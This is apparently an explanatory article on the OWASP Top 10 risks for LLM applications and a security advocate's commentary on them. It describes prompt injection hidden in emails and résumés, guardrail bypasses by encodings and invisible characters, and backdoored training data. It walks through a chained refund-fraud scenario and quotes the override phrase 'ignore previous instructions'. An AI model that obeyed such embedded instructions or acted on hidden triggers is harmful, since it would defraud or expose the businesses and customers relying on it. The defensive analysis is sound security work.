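# Steve Giguere on the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

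## The OWASP list and Steve Giguere's background

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of the most serious security risks in software that uses large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots and a growing number of programs that act for their users. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community that offers free guidance on software security, published the first edition in 2023 and the third in August 2026. Steve Giguere, a security specialist at Check Point Software Technologies, has been explaining risks of this kind to developers since 2025. The list grew out of application security, which is also Giguere's background. It is the practice of finding, preventing and fixing weaknesses in software, from design through operation.

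### From web applications to language models

OWASP's best-known publication is an older Top 10, for web applications. In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Steve Wilson says that Jeff Williams, one of OWASP's founders, wrote the first version in 2001, when most developers had little idea how to build a secure website. Wilson, a software executive, founded the LLM project and borrowed the format. In the spring of 2023 he found plenty of research on AI security in general but very little organised work on LLMs. He gathered the available papers and blog posts, had ChatGPT summarise them, then gave it a few entries from the web list and asked for a draft in the same style. Wilson sent the result to Williams without mentioning that ChatGPT had written most of it, and Williams was encouraging.

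The first public version followed in August 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*. OWASP (2024) announced the 2025 edition in November 2024. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of AI security experts for the 2026 edition. Wilson led the work with a co-lead from Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. Each entry has a definition, examples, attack scenarios and advice on prevention. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Wilson (2024) told an audience that the list is meant for developers and application-security teams. There is a separate checklist for security chiefs and compliance officers.

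The ranking relies heavily on expert judgement. For 2026, the project also tested that judgement against thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026), and the two did not always agree. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third edition in a row, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to companies working so hard to stop injection that few clear cases reach the public databases. That may well be right, but the same explanation could be given for any risk that experts fear and that seldom appears in the records. The ranks are better read as informed opinions about priorities than as measured frequencies.

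Five of the ten entries matter most for software that reads text from strangers and acts on it. A shop's customer-service assistant can illustrate all five. It reads incoming email, looks up orders in the shop's database, drafts replies and can issue refunds. This makes it an agent, a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools.

### Prompt injection

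Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type it into a chat window or, in an indirect injection, hide it in a web page, file or email that the model reads later.

The weakness arises because the developer's instructions to the refund assistant, the shop's returns policy and the body of a customer's email all reach the model as one run of text. OWASP's 2023 entry, *LLM01*, explains that models do not separate instructions from outside data. A prompt has no equivalent of the slot for a customer's name in a well-written database query, where anything the customer enters is treated only as a name.

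Suppose a customer writes to ask about a late parcel and adds, in white text on a white background, a request that the reply open with a short poem about otters. Staff wouldn't notice the hidden line, but the model reads it and includes the poem. Wilson describes a real experiment with the same technique, in which a résumé contained an instruction, written in invisible characters, for an AI screening tool to give the candidate the top rating.

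OWASP concedes that no foolproof prevention exists inside the model. Its main countermeasure is therefore least privilege, an old rule applied outside the model that gives a user or program only the access its task requires. The model should have its own credentials with minimal access, and a person should approve privileged operations such as deleting email. Marking outside content as untrusted also helps, though it only limits that content's influence. In the 2026 text, OWASP goes further and tells developers to design the surrounding system on the assumption that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict in advance what the model may do and where its output may go.

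Many products offer guardrails, which are filters or checks on a model's input, its output, or what the system may do. Wilson's slides present guardrails and a strong system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) as a first line of defence, then list ways around the guardrails: unusual character encodings, compressed data, emojis, invisible characters, and foreign languages. A filter that stops most misuse is still worth having, but it doesn't justify letting the assistant issue unlimited refunds.

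### Improper output handling

Improper output handling, which the first edition called insecure output handling, occurs when an application passes a model's output to other software without checking it. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* points out that anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so an application that trusts the output gives that person indirect access to the software that receives it. Web developers have known the resulting attacks for decades. In cross-site scripting, a browser runs an attacker's code as part of a page the user trusts. In SQL injection, text that should be treated as data changes a database command. If the application passes the output to a system shell, the attacker may be able to run programs on the server.

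In the shop, staff read the assistant's summaries on a web dashboard. A customer's email contains the word "hello" wrapped in the HTML tags for a large heading. The summary repeats the tags, and the dashboard shows "hello" as a large heading instead of showing the tags as ordinary characters. The heading is harmless, but the browser has treated part of a stranger's email as page code, and a script could have reached it the same way.

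OWASP's main advice is to treat the model like any other user. Developers should validate its output before passing it to a backend function, and encode it for its destination. This means using HTML encoding for web pages and parameterised queries, which keep data separate from the command, for databases. OWASP refers readers to its existing Application Security Verification Standard for details. Most of the advice would be familiar to web developers, except that the untrusted input now comes from a component they installed themselves.

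Checks of this kind only catch output that is dangerous in form. This limit matters for the refund assistant because a request to refund £40 on order 1182 may be well formed even when nobody should pay it.

### Data and model poisoning

Poisoning is tampering with a model or its data so that the model later misbehaves. OWASP called this risk training data poisoning in 2023, and the later name reflects a wider scope. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers pre-training, in which a model learns from general text; fine-tuning, which adapts it to a task; and embedding, which turns text into lists of numbers that software can search by meaning. It also warns about shared model files that run malicious code when someone loads them.

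Suppose the shop fine-tunes its assistant on old support conversations. Over several months, a prankster has called the returns desk "the Department of Regret" in dozens of messages, and polite staff have played along. The assistant now uses the name with everybody. A more serious attacker would plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. The shop could test this assistant for weeks and find nothing wrong because none of the tests contained the trigger.

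Wilson's slides use the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Coordinated attacks started within hours, the bot began posting racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down. Wilson classes the episode as both prompt injection and data poisoning. The two categories can overlap when a system learns from its conversations, because a planted message can work as an injection and later become training data.

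The main countermeasure is to know where data came from. OWASP recommends tracking the origin of each dataset and every change to it, using an inventory called a bill of materials, and verifying the data at each stage of development. Version control for datasets makes later tampering visible. These measures work best on data the developer controls. A business that rents its model from an AI company cannot inspect the pre-training text, so in practice it focuses on its own support conversations and reference documents.

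### Sensitive information disclosure

Sensitive information disclosure occurs when a model or its application reveals private, secret or proprietary data, such as personal details, health records, passwords, business plans and sometimes the workings of the model itself. The data may have been in the training material, or the application may have fetched it to answer a question. This can happen without an attack. For example, if a customer named Jones asks what he ordered last spring and the assistant searches by surname, it may show him another Jones's order.

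OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* recommends removing or masking sensitive material before training, and applying least privilege to the data the system can access at runtime. A developer can also use the system prompt to tell the assistant never to discuss other customers. OWASP says this gives some protection, but the model may not always comply, and prompt injection can bypass the instruction. Wilson advises assuming that the user can access any backend data the AI can.

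The shop can fix this with a lookup tool that returns only the orders of the customer whose identity it has verified, regardless of the surname the model supplies. The same OWASP entry also lists more elaborate techniques, such as adding statistical noise to data and computing on encrypted data. These can help protect training data, but they would not have prevented the gnome incident.

### Excessive agency

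Excessive agency means giving a model-based system more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it without reference to any particular cause of failure. An injected instruction, an ambiguous request or a mistake by the model may each lead to damage, so the developer needs to consider what the system could do if it fails.

OWASP traces the problem to three root causes, and the refund assistant could easily have them all:

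- **Excessive functionality.** The shop wanted a tool that issues refunds. The one it installed can also change a customer's bank details.
- **Excessive permissions.** The assistant only needs to read the orders table, but its database account can alter and delete every table.
- **Excessive autonomy.** Refunds of any size go out without a person looking at them.

In a harmless failure, a customer might write "I'd give this kettle back if I could, ha ha" and receive a full refund for a kettle she is happy with.

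To address these causes, OWASP advises developers to remove tools and functions the task does not need, cut permissions to the minimum, and have a person approve high-impact actions. It also tells them to put authorisation in the systems that carry out the action rather than let the model decide what is allowed. In the shop, the payment system itself would check that the order exists, that it belongs to this customer, that the amount does not exceed the price and that nobody has refunded it already. Logging and rate limits come lower in OWASP's advice because they do not prevent excessive agency, but they limit the damage and give someone a chance to notice repeated refunds early.

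### How the risks chain together

One email can exploit most of the five entries. An attacker sends the shop a routine complaint containing a hidden instruction to find a recent large order and refund it to an account given in the email. The model follows the instruction, which is prompt injection. Its lookup tool can access every customer's orders, so the model finds one belonging to somebody else and quotes the details in its reply, which is sensitive information disclosure. The application passes the model's refund request to the payment system without checking it against the customer's account. This is improper output handling. The payment system accepts any order and any destination without human approval, so the refund goes through. This is excessive agency. If the shop later fine-tunes the assistant on its "resolved" cases, the training data will include the fraud as an example of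 good service, and the attacker will have poisoned the data without any extra work.

The consultancy Kroll describes a similar but shorter chain. To let users invite others by email address, a chatbot calls an internal interface that can also delete users and assign roles. An attacker uses prompt injection to influence the chatbot. Excessive agency gives the chatbot access to the other functions, and insecure output handling lets the attacker's request through.

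Some defences in such a chain matter more than others. Better filtering of incoming email makes the first step less likely, but a payment system that refuses to refund one customer's order to another person's account stops the theft even if every earlier step succeeds. OWASP's mailbox scenario supports this reading. In it, a malicious email tricks a personal assistant into forwarding private messages to the attacker. OWASP suggests using a tool that can only read mail, using a read-only login, or requiring the user to press "send", none of which prevents the injection itself.

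### How the ranking has moved

The five risks have changed places a good deal since 2023, and two have changed names.

| Risk (current name) | 2023 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Improper output handling | 2 (as insecure output handling) | 5 | 10 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 (as training data poisoning) | 4 | 5 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
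| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |

OWASP's own entry pages give the order for 2023 and 2025. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives the full order for 2026, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* and the co-lead's post for Zenity agree with it. OWASP's September 2026 press release supports the third place of excessive agency only through a supporter's statement, in which Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury calls it "now number three". The release does not mention the tenth place of improper output handling, which comes only from the other three accounts.

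Real Python links the rise of excessive agency to applications that give models more tools. The co-lead's post cites the incident data, and Bargury adds that this is the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record match most clearly. Zenity sells controls for agents, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the explanation fits the way people now use these systems. The fall of improper output handling to tenth place is easier to misread. All ten categories from 2025 remain on the 2026 list, and the Zenity post counts this flaw among those that turn inert text into an incident once other software trusts it. A developer who dropped output checks because of the new ranking would reopen some of the oldest vulnerabilities in web security.

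### Steve Giguere

Giguere worked in aerospace, telecoms and automotive, then spent about a decade on securing software "from code to cloud", according to SANS's *Stephen Giguere*, a biography from his time as a developer advocate for Prisma Cloud, Palo Alto Networks' cloud-security product. In that decade he established practices in large organisations for DevSecOps, which builds security checks into the everyday work of developing and running software. He specialised in cloud application security at Prisma Cloud and holds a security certification for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many machines. He co-wrote *Cloud Native Application Protection Platforms*, an O'Reilly book on products that protect cloud software from development through to operation. AbeBooks' *Stephen Giguere* also lists a YouTube channel he co-hosts, "wired_in", and a post as Chief AI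 Advocate at a company it names as Stealth AI. In his Sessionize speaker profile, *Steve Giguere*, he describes years "at the frontlines of Application and Cloud Native Security" and says that AI could do much for security while introducing vulnerabilities that people often miss. By summer 2025 he was at Lakera, which sells software to protect LLM applications. By June 2026, when Jackson (2026), in *Check Point Technologies*, interviewed him, he was Principal AI Security Advocate at Check Point, a larger security vendor that has joined with Lakera to offer a combined product. An advocate at such a firm explains the field to customers and developers and helps sell the firm's products.

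The public record of what Giguere has said about these risks consists only of two signed posts for Lakera, including the August 2025 opinion piece *From Alexa Mishearing You to AI Agents Acting on It*, announcements of talks in July 2025, a webinar he hosted in June 2026 and the press interview of the same month. No known recording, slide deck or transcript shows him going through the OWASP list entry by entry, so the definitions and countermeasures for the five risks come from OWASP rather than from him. A slide deck titled with the list's name is credited to Steve Wilson, not Giguere.

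## Summer 2025: presenting AI security as application security

In July 2025 Lakera advertised two talks in which Giguere would present AI security as part of application security, the field he already worked in. A week after the second talk's scheduled date, he published an opinion piece about voice assistants that explains his reasoning more fully.

### The July talks

Lakera scheduled Giguere's webinar *AI Security Is Application Security* for 29 July 2025. He was to give a session with the same title and nearly the same agenda on the evening of 30 July at Lakera's San Francisco office, for no more than 25 people. Without a recording of either talk, the announcements show only what Lakera planned.

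Lakera aimed both talks at security architects, chief information security officers and other technical staff with a say in security, whereas Wilson's project wrote its list mainly for developers. The announcements name prompt injection, misuse of an agent's tools, misuse of models, data leakage and flaws in the supply chain, meaning the outside models, data and code that an application depends on. They don't mention OWASP, but most of these risks have a counterpart on its list. Data leakage is close to sensitive information disclosure, tool misuse is close to excessive agency, and the supply chain has its own entry in the 2025 edition. The announcements leave out improper output handling, which is a little surprising given the title, because web developers would find it the most familiar risk on the list.

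Lakera promised to clear up misconceptions that keep teams from securing their AI systems, and then to show good practice, from red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) to designing systems that include agents. The agenda ended with a look at Lakera Guard, the company's filter for LLM applications. Nothing in the agenda explains the title, and Lakera's promise to cover "new risk dimensions" fits poorly with the idea that AI security is an existing discipline.

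### From a misheard command to a harmful action

The post of 6 August begins with a comedy video in which two Scottish men shout "eleven" at a lift that cannot understand them. Giguere imagines Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, ordering a stuffed elephant when someone wanted an alarm for 11 p.m. He then discusses 2018 research on Alexa "skills", voice apps that outside developers publish for it. An attacker could publish a skill named "Capital Won" and receive customers who had asked for the bank Capital One. Giguere calls this skill squatting.

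The example and the name come from different research teams. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2018) used the Capital One example in *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* and called the attack voice squatting. They found that it could use longer names as well as similar-sounding ones, because Alexa looked for the longest skill name that matched the command. A customer who said "open Capital One please" could end up in a skill named "Capital One Please". To test the idea on real users, the team published four skills that imitated a popular one for sleep sounds, taking care not to collect private information. More than 2,699 people invoked them within a month, and some of their commands made sense only for the original skill.

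The term skill squatting comes from *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2018). The researchers took recordings of 188 words by 60 American speakers and played each recording to Alexa 50 times. Alexa transcribed 68.9% of them correctly, but for 24 words it repeatedly made the same mistake. The researchers then built 27 pairs of test skills with names that Alexa tended to confuse, and in 25 pairs it opened the wrong one at least once. "Coal" opened "Call" every time, while "Boil" never opened "Boyle". These tests all took place in a developer environment, but the public store had one skill about the band Phish and another about fish. One reviewer who wanted facts about the band complained of getting a fact about fish.

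Giguere writes that the attack worked "far too well" and blames the lack of any confirmation step. According to Kumar and colleagues, Alexa users had to enable a skill before using it until Amazon dropped this requirement in April 2017. The change made existing speech recognition errors easier to exploit.

The post's main argument is that the same kind of misunderstanding does more damage once a system can act. An agent that mishears a command might approve a payment, delete an account or use a tool it shouldn't. Suppose the shop's refund assistant also takes a thousand phone calls a day and misunderstands one in a hundred. If it can only give opening hours, ten callers a day hear the wrong time, but if it can issue refunds, the shop may pay out ten times a day by mistake, with no attacker involved. This is the reasoning behind OWASP's entry on excessive agency.

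The past was less harmless than this contrast suggests, though. By 2018 people could already do everyday banking through Alexa, and Zhang and colleagues warned that squatting could expose home addresses and financial data. Giguere's own Capital Won example is also harmful, since it is a phishing attack. He cites no case in which an agent misheard someone and caused a loss, so his argument is a forecast. It is a reasonable one, because it doesn't depend on a change in how often machines mishear.

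### The case against keyword filters

Giguere's sharpest criticism of his own industry is that much AI security still relies on keyword lists and regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. These worked for web forms, where developers knew roughly what bad input looked like. He compares using them to protect a language model to stopping a chainsaw with an oven mitt, because an attacker can use a synonym, a metaphor or a misspelling. His main evidence is "Pronunciation Bypass", a technique that security researchers at 0din.ai disclosed. It uses a text prompt to make a model interpret words by their sound, so a filter that checks spelling misses the request.

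In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave a similar warning in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* about blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase them. In the refund assistant, a filter might block the phrase "ignore previous instructions" and still pass an email that reads "the returns policy changed this morning, and otters now qualify for free delivery". No word in that sentence is suspicious, so a filter would need the actual policy to catch it.

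Regular expressions are still useful for data with a fixed format. A short pattern can catch most card numbers in an outgoing reply, and it gives the same result for the same number every time. Lakera itself offers regular expressions in Guard for protecting proprietary data. Giguere's objection holds for filters meant to recognise an attacker's intent, and developers who removed every pattern check because of it would lose some simple protection against leaks.

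### Four defences for agents that listen

The post proposes four defences, each in a single line and without test results. Giguere doesn't connect them to the OWASP list, but each fits fairly clearly under one of its entries.

He calls the first "semantic guardrails", meaning filters that judge a request's purpose instead of its wording. They apply mainly to prompt injection, but they can also catch some disclosures of sensitive information in the output. Such a filter might notice that the otter email is an attempt to change the shop's policy. But the filter is usually a model itself and can also be fooled. Research including Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) and *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that guardrails and models' own defences can do well on familiar attacks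 and still fail against new or persistent ones. In *Prompt injection* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison judges such results by the standard of application security, where "99% is a failing grade" because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

"Multimodal coherence checks" compare the voice, the transcript and the context to work out what the speaker meant. If a caller asks to return two lamps and the transcript has "two lambs", the order history should show that the caller meant lamps. Such a check could expose a prompt injection hidden in audio, or stop an honest mistake before an agent with too much agency acts on it. It helps much less when both readings are plausible, as with orders for fifteen or fifty candles. In that case, the assistant would do better to ask.

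The third proposal, "phonetic risk fuzzing", adapts fuzzing, an old method of software testing in which testers feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to see which ones break it. Here the inputs would be difficult or deliberately misleading pronunciations, and the aim would be to find openings for spoken prompt injection before an attacker does. The Alexa experiments suggest that this could work for consistent errors such as "coal" and "call". But Kumar and colleagues found that for 56.4% of the words the errors were uncommon and followed no obvious pattern, so a tester would have difficulty predicting them.

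The last defence, which Giguere calls "role-constrained agent actions", limits what an agent may do according to how confident the system is in its input. It falls under excessive agency. The assistant could answer a question about opening hours on a poor phone line but would need a clear request before it refunded anything. The weakness is that confidence is only the system's estimate of how well it understood the input. A fraudster who speaks clearly would score highly, and a recogniser that makes the same error every time may well assign it high confidence.

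None of the four deals with poisoned training data, or with the encoding and validation that prevent improper output handling. The post also leaves out the most obvious limit on an agent, which is withholding permissions it doesn't need, even when the request is clear. Giguere mentions least privilege and separation of duties (splitting a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone) but leaves these "philosophical discussions" for a later post.

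That post doesn't seem to have appeared, at least under an obvious title. Plushcap, an index of company blogs, credits Giguere with five other Lakera posts, for a total of at least six under his name. Their subjects include a scoring system for agent vulnerabilities, a specification for connecting agents to tools, and OWASP's separate list for agents. Any of them might discuss permissions, but none has "least privilege" in its title. The closest match in the index is a post on over-privileged tools, which Lakera credited to its team.

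### What carries over from application security

Other people close to the OWASP project share the view in the title of the July talks. Ads Dawson, a founding member of the project, compares LLM security with protecting APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. In Synack's *Ads Dawson on developing the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Models*, Dawson describes prompt injection, data leakage and insecure output handling as "extensions of problems we know how to solve". This isn't entirely independent support for Giguere, since Dawson appeared with Lakera's chief executive in Lakera's webinar on the list, *How Enterprises Can Secure AI Applications*. Wilson made a milder version of the point in a 2025 talk for IT Revolution, saying that, in hindsight, nobody should be surprised by an injection flaw on the list.

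Threat modelling applies to AI systems almost unchanged. It means working out who might attack a system, where they could get in and why. Dawson wants teams to do this at the design stage and to ask which model they are using, how they deploy it and which interfaces an attacker can reach. By doing this, the shop's team would quickly see that anyone with an email address can send text to a program that controls refunds. They could then separate the incoming email from the refund controls before building anything.

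The habit of treating output as untrusted also still applies, and has some experimental support. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested nine defence configurations against an automated attacker that learned from its failures. The only defence that held was a check on the model's responses in ordinary application code, which allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The test concerned secrets embedded in the system, though, and code can recognise a leaked secret more easily than a wrongful refund.

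Least privilege may be the most valuable of the older practices. In SE Radio's *Max Corbridge on Securing AI Agents* (2026), Corbridge puts it first among the defences for agents, together with separating privileges, and treats guardrails as a useful but imperfect extra layer. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) applies the same rule but adds that a permission that looks harmless alone may be dangerous in combination with others, because an agent plans and chains actions across several systems without a person approving each step.

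David C passes on a simple way to apply the rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing information from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. When the refund assistant reads a customer's email, it could look up her orders and request a return, because she could do both herself, but it could not change another customer's bank details.

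Willison also recommends a rule from Meta that an unsupervised agent should do no more than two of three things in one session: read untrusted material, reach sensitive systems or data, and change things or communicate with the outside world. The refund assistant does all three, so under Meta's rule a person or another reliable check has to approve what it does. Willison adds that even two can be dangerous, since an agent that reads a stranger's text and can change things may do harm without access to private data.

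### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

The comparison with older flaws is much weaker for prompt injection itself. Parameterised queries solved SQL injection by keeping data separate from the command, so if a customer types "show every order" into the surname field, the database only searches for somebody with that surname.

A language model has no such separation. David C explains that the model only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text so far. Researchers try to train models to prioritise the developer's instructions, or they mark outside text as data. These methods can make an attack harder, but they add a distinction that isn't built into the technology. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one parameterised queries provide for SQL injection.

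The NCSC post instead compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", an older security term for a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix a conventional confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". He advises developers to plan for the model still being tricked, using ordinary code to restrict what the system can do and logs to reveal attacks in progress. Failed tool calls deserve attention because an attacker will probably need several attempts. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit an LLM.

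This contradicts Dawson, who lists prompt injection first among the problems "we know how to solve". David C has the better argument here, because the known solution to SQL injection depends on a boundary that models lack. Dawson is more convincing on over-permissive integrations and unsafe output, because those flaws are in the surrounding software, which developers can fix.

Giguere's title is also only partly right. Application security supplies most of the methods for containing a compromised model, but experience with it can also mislead. David C has noticed that many security professionals with a web background assume prompt injection works like SQL injection. A team that made this mistake might spend months looking for the equivalent of a parameterised query and never limit the refunds the assistant can issue. The history of SQL injection is also a warning. It peaked around 2010, after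 many websites had come to depend on databases without adequate protection, and it took a decade of breaches to bring about safer defaults.

### Which risks Lakera says its products cover

Lakera has a commercial interest here, but its own account of its products is a useful check on the sales pitch. In an unsigned post, Lakera rates two of them, Guard and Red, against every entry on the 2025 list. Guard filters a running application's inputs and outputs, and Red tests applications for weaknesses during development. The ratings for the five main risks and the supply chain are as follows.

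| Risk on the 2025 list | Lakera Guard | Lakera Red |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Strong | Strong |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Strong | Strong |
| Supply chain | Not applicable | Limited |
| Data and model poisoning | Strong | Strong |
| Improper output handling | Limited | Strong |
| Excessive agency | Limited | Strong |

The lower ratings are the most believable, since a vendor has little reason to understate what its product can do. Lakera concedes that excessive agency is mainly a design problem, and that preventing improper output handling requires developers to integrate the model properly with other software. Guard can spot some attempts to exploit these flaws, but it can't remove the unnecessary bank-details function from the shop's refund tool. On these two risks, the company's own ratings support the claim that AI security is application security.

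The "Strong" ratings need more caution because Lakera gives no test results with them and uses the word differently for its two products. For Red it means that a test can reveal a problem, which someone then has to fix, whereas for Guard it means detection while the application is running. Lakera also writes that Guard "stops" threats such as prompt attacks, but David C advises buyers to beware of products that claim to stop prompt injection. In the August post, Giguere similarly credits Guard with making text-only systems relatively easy to contain, a few paragraphs after describing how fragile guardrails can be.

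The rating for poisoning is the hardest to accept. Lakera bases it on Guard's ability to detect triggers and harmful outputs, but a trigger can be an ordinary phrase, and the output may look harmless to a general filter. If the shop's assistant had learned to call the returns desk "the Department of Regret", Guard would not flag it unless someone had already written a rule for it.

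## 2025 to 2026: scoring and limiting the risks of AI agents

In another Lakera post later in 2025, Giguere wrote about measuring the damage a flaw can do once an agent can act on it. He argued that the usual way of rating software flaws fails for agents and recommended a new OWASP scoring system. The formula he gave could make a critical flaw look moderate, and OWASP replaced it in March 2026.

### The complaints against CVSS

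The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and how much damage an attack would do, and a calculator turns the answers into a score. Many security teams use these scores to decide what to fix first.

Plushcap's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* names Giguere as the post's author but gives no date. The post almost certainly appeared between 30 July and 2 December 2025. It uses the formula from AIVSS version 0.5, which OWASP released on 30 July according to TrustThink's *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2025), and it was online by 2 December.

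In the post, on Lakera's site, Giguere mainly complains that people mistake severity for risk. A score of 9.8 causes alarm and a 5.0 goes into the backlog, although attackers choose whatever is easiest and most profitable. He reports that many people call patching by CVSS alone "security theatre". He suggests also using the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw, and the US government's list of flaws that attackers have already used. He accepts that CVSS is designed to measure severity, so he is criticizing its users more than the system itself.

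He also criticizes CVSS itself because analysts give the same flaw different scores, the scores come out some time after the flaw becomes public, and it handles chained attacks poorly. In the shop's refund fraud, for example, the flaws in the lookup tool and the payment system might each get only a modest score. The current version, CVSS v4.0, partly addresses this problem by rating damage to other systems separately from damage to the system with the flaw.

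### From excessive agency to a score

OWASP's answer is the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It starts with the CVSS score and adds a second rating for the agent, the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS). In OWASP's version 0.5, the assessor gives each of ten characteristics 0 if the agent lacks it, 0.5 if it is limited and 1 if it is unrestricted, then adds them up. The characteristics are:

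- autonomy, tool use and planning;
- memory and awareness of context;
- changes of identity or role, and interaction with other agents;
- unpredictability, opacity and the ability to modify itself.

Autonomy and tool use overlap heavily with excessive agency, but OWASP's entry on excessive agency concerns powers beyond what the task needs, while the AARS counts an agent's powers whether needed or not. A refund assistant gets points for issuing refunds even if that is its whole job. The other characteristics add further risks. An agent with long-term memory, for instance, may still follow a planted instruction weeks after receiving the email that contained it.

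Giguere says the purpose is to find out how much worse a flaw gets "when agents think, act, and conspire". OWASP later gave the more concrete example of SQL injection, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

Giguere was recommending a system he had worked on. OWASP names him as a key contributor in versions 0.5 and 0.8. The project's co-lead, Huang, also names him as one in *Decoding the Future of AI Security*, with two of his Lakera colleagues, Sam Watts and chief executive David Haber. These lists don't show what each person did. In the post, Giguere writes that Lakera's experience helped shape three risk categories: misuse of tools, failures that spread from one agent to others, and actions that nobody can trace afterwards. He doesn't claim to have helped develop the formula.

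### The formula in the post

The post gives this equation:

AIVSS = ((CVSS + AARS) / 2) × ThM

ThM, the Threat Multiplier, depends on whether attackers are using the flaw. If they are, it is 1, and the AIVSS score is the average of the other two numbers.

If a flaw has a CVSS score of 5.0 and the agent has an AARS of 9.0, the average is 7.0, which moves the flaw from Medium to High. Giguere has in mind cases like this, where a bug that looks moderate becomes more serious when a powerful agent is involved.

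A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 in a simple agent with an AARS of 2.0 would score 5.9. A Critical flaw under active attack would then be rated Medium, and a team working down from the highest score would fix the moderate flaw first. In a program with no agent, the critical flaw would keep its 9.8, so adding a simple agent lowers the score by almost four points without making the program safer.

The average exceeds the CVSS score only when the AARS is higher than the CVSS score, so a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 would need an AARS of 10 to end up higher. Averaging therefore doesn't layer the agent's risk on top of CVSS, which is how Giguere describes the new system. Of OWASP's own ten examples in version 0.5, eight end up below their CVSS score, one is unchanged after rounding and only one rises.

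The score falls most in a supply-chain example, in which an attacker slips code into a popular open-source library and takes over any machine that starts an agent built with it. The CVSS score is 9.3 and the AIVSS score is 5.0. OWASP explains that the agent is only the victim and adds little to the danger, so the low AARS "correctly moderates" the CVSS score. That is a good reason not to raise the score, but it doesn't justify lowering it by more than four points for a complete takeover.

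Giguere writes that the Threat Multiplier raises the score when attackers are using a flaw, which is only half right. In version 0.5, the multiplier is 1 for active attacks and 0.97 when a working exploit exists, and OWASP suggests 0.91 when nobody knows of one. It therefore can't lift a score above the average, but it reduces the score less as the threat grows. The moderate flaw above scores 6.4 with no known exploit, 6.8 with a working one and 7.0 under attack. That range is small, given Giguere's complaint that CVSS scores give teams too little information about what attackers actually do.

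### The revised formula

Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the new version to 19 March 2026. OWASP now calculates the score in two steps:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × ThM

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The factor sum is the total of the ten ratings. The post called this total the AARS, but AARS now means the points the agent adds. The term 10 − CVSS is the difference between the CVSS score and the maximum of 10, and the factor sum determines how much of that difference the agent adds.

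With active attacks and no mitigation, both multipliers are 1. The moderate flaw gets 5.0 + (5.0 × 0.9), or 9.5. The critical flaw gets 9.8 + (0.2 × 0.2), or 9.84, which rounds to 9.8. Averaging no longer lowers a critical flaw's score, because an agent's risk can only add points to the CVSS score. The Threat Multiplier still cannot exceed 1, but it now reduces only the added points. With no known exploit, its value is 0.5, and the moderate flaw gets 7.3. Giguere's description of a layer on top of CVSS fits this formula much better than the one he printed.

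The mitigation factor can still push a score below CVSS. It is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones, though OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional. With strong defences the critical flaw falls to 6.6, which is again Medium. This discount at least has a sensible basis, since OWASP tells assessors to assume no mitigation unless they can demonstrate otherwise. But because no score before mitigation can exceed 10, a flaw with strong defences can never score above 6.7, and so can never count as High or Critical. A company that counted a guardrail as a strong defence because it had stopped familiar attacks could hide a serious problem.

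OWASP applied each formula to ten examples, with these results:

| Example | CVSS | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Attack on an agent that directs others | 8.3, later 9.4 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 5.7 | 8.9 |
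| Unsafe control of critical systems | 6.9 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| Supply chain attack | 9.3 | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| Untraceable actions | 5.3 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

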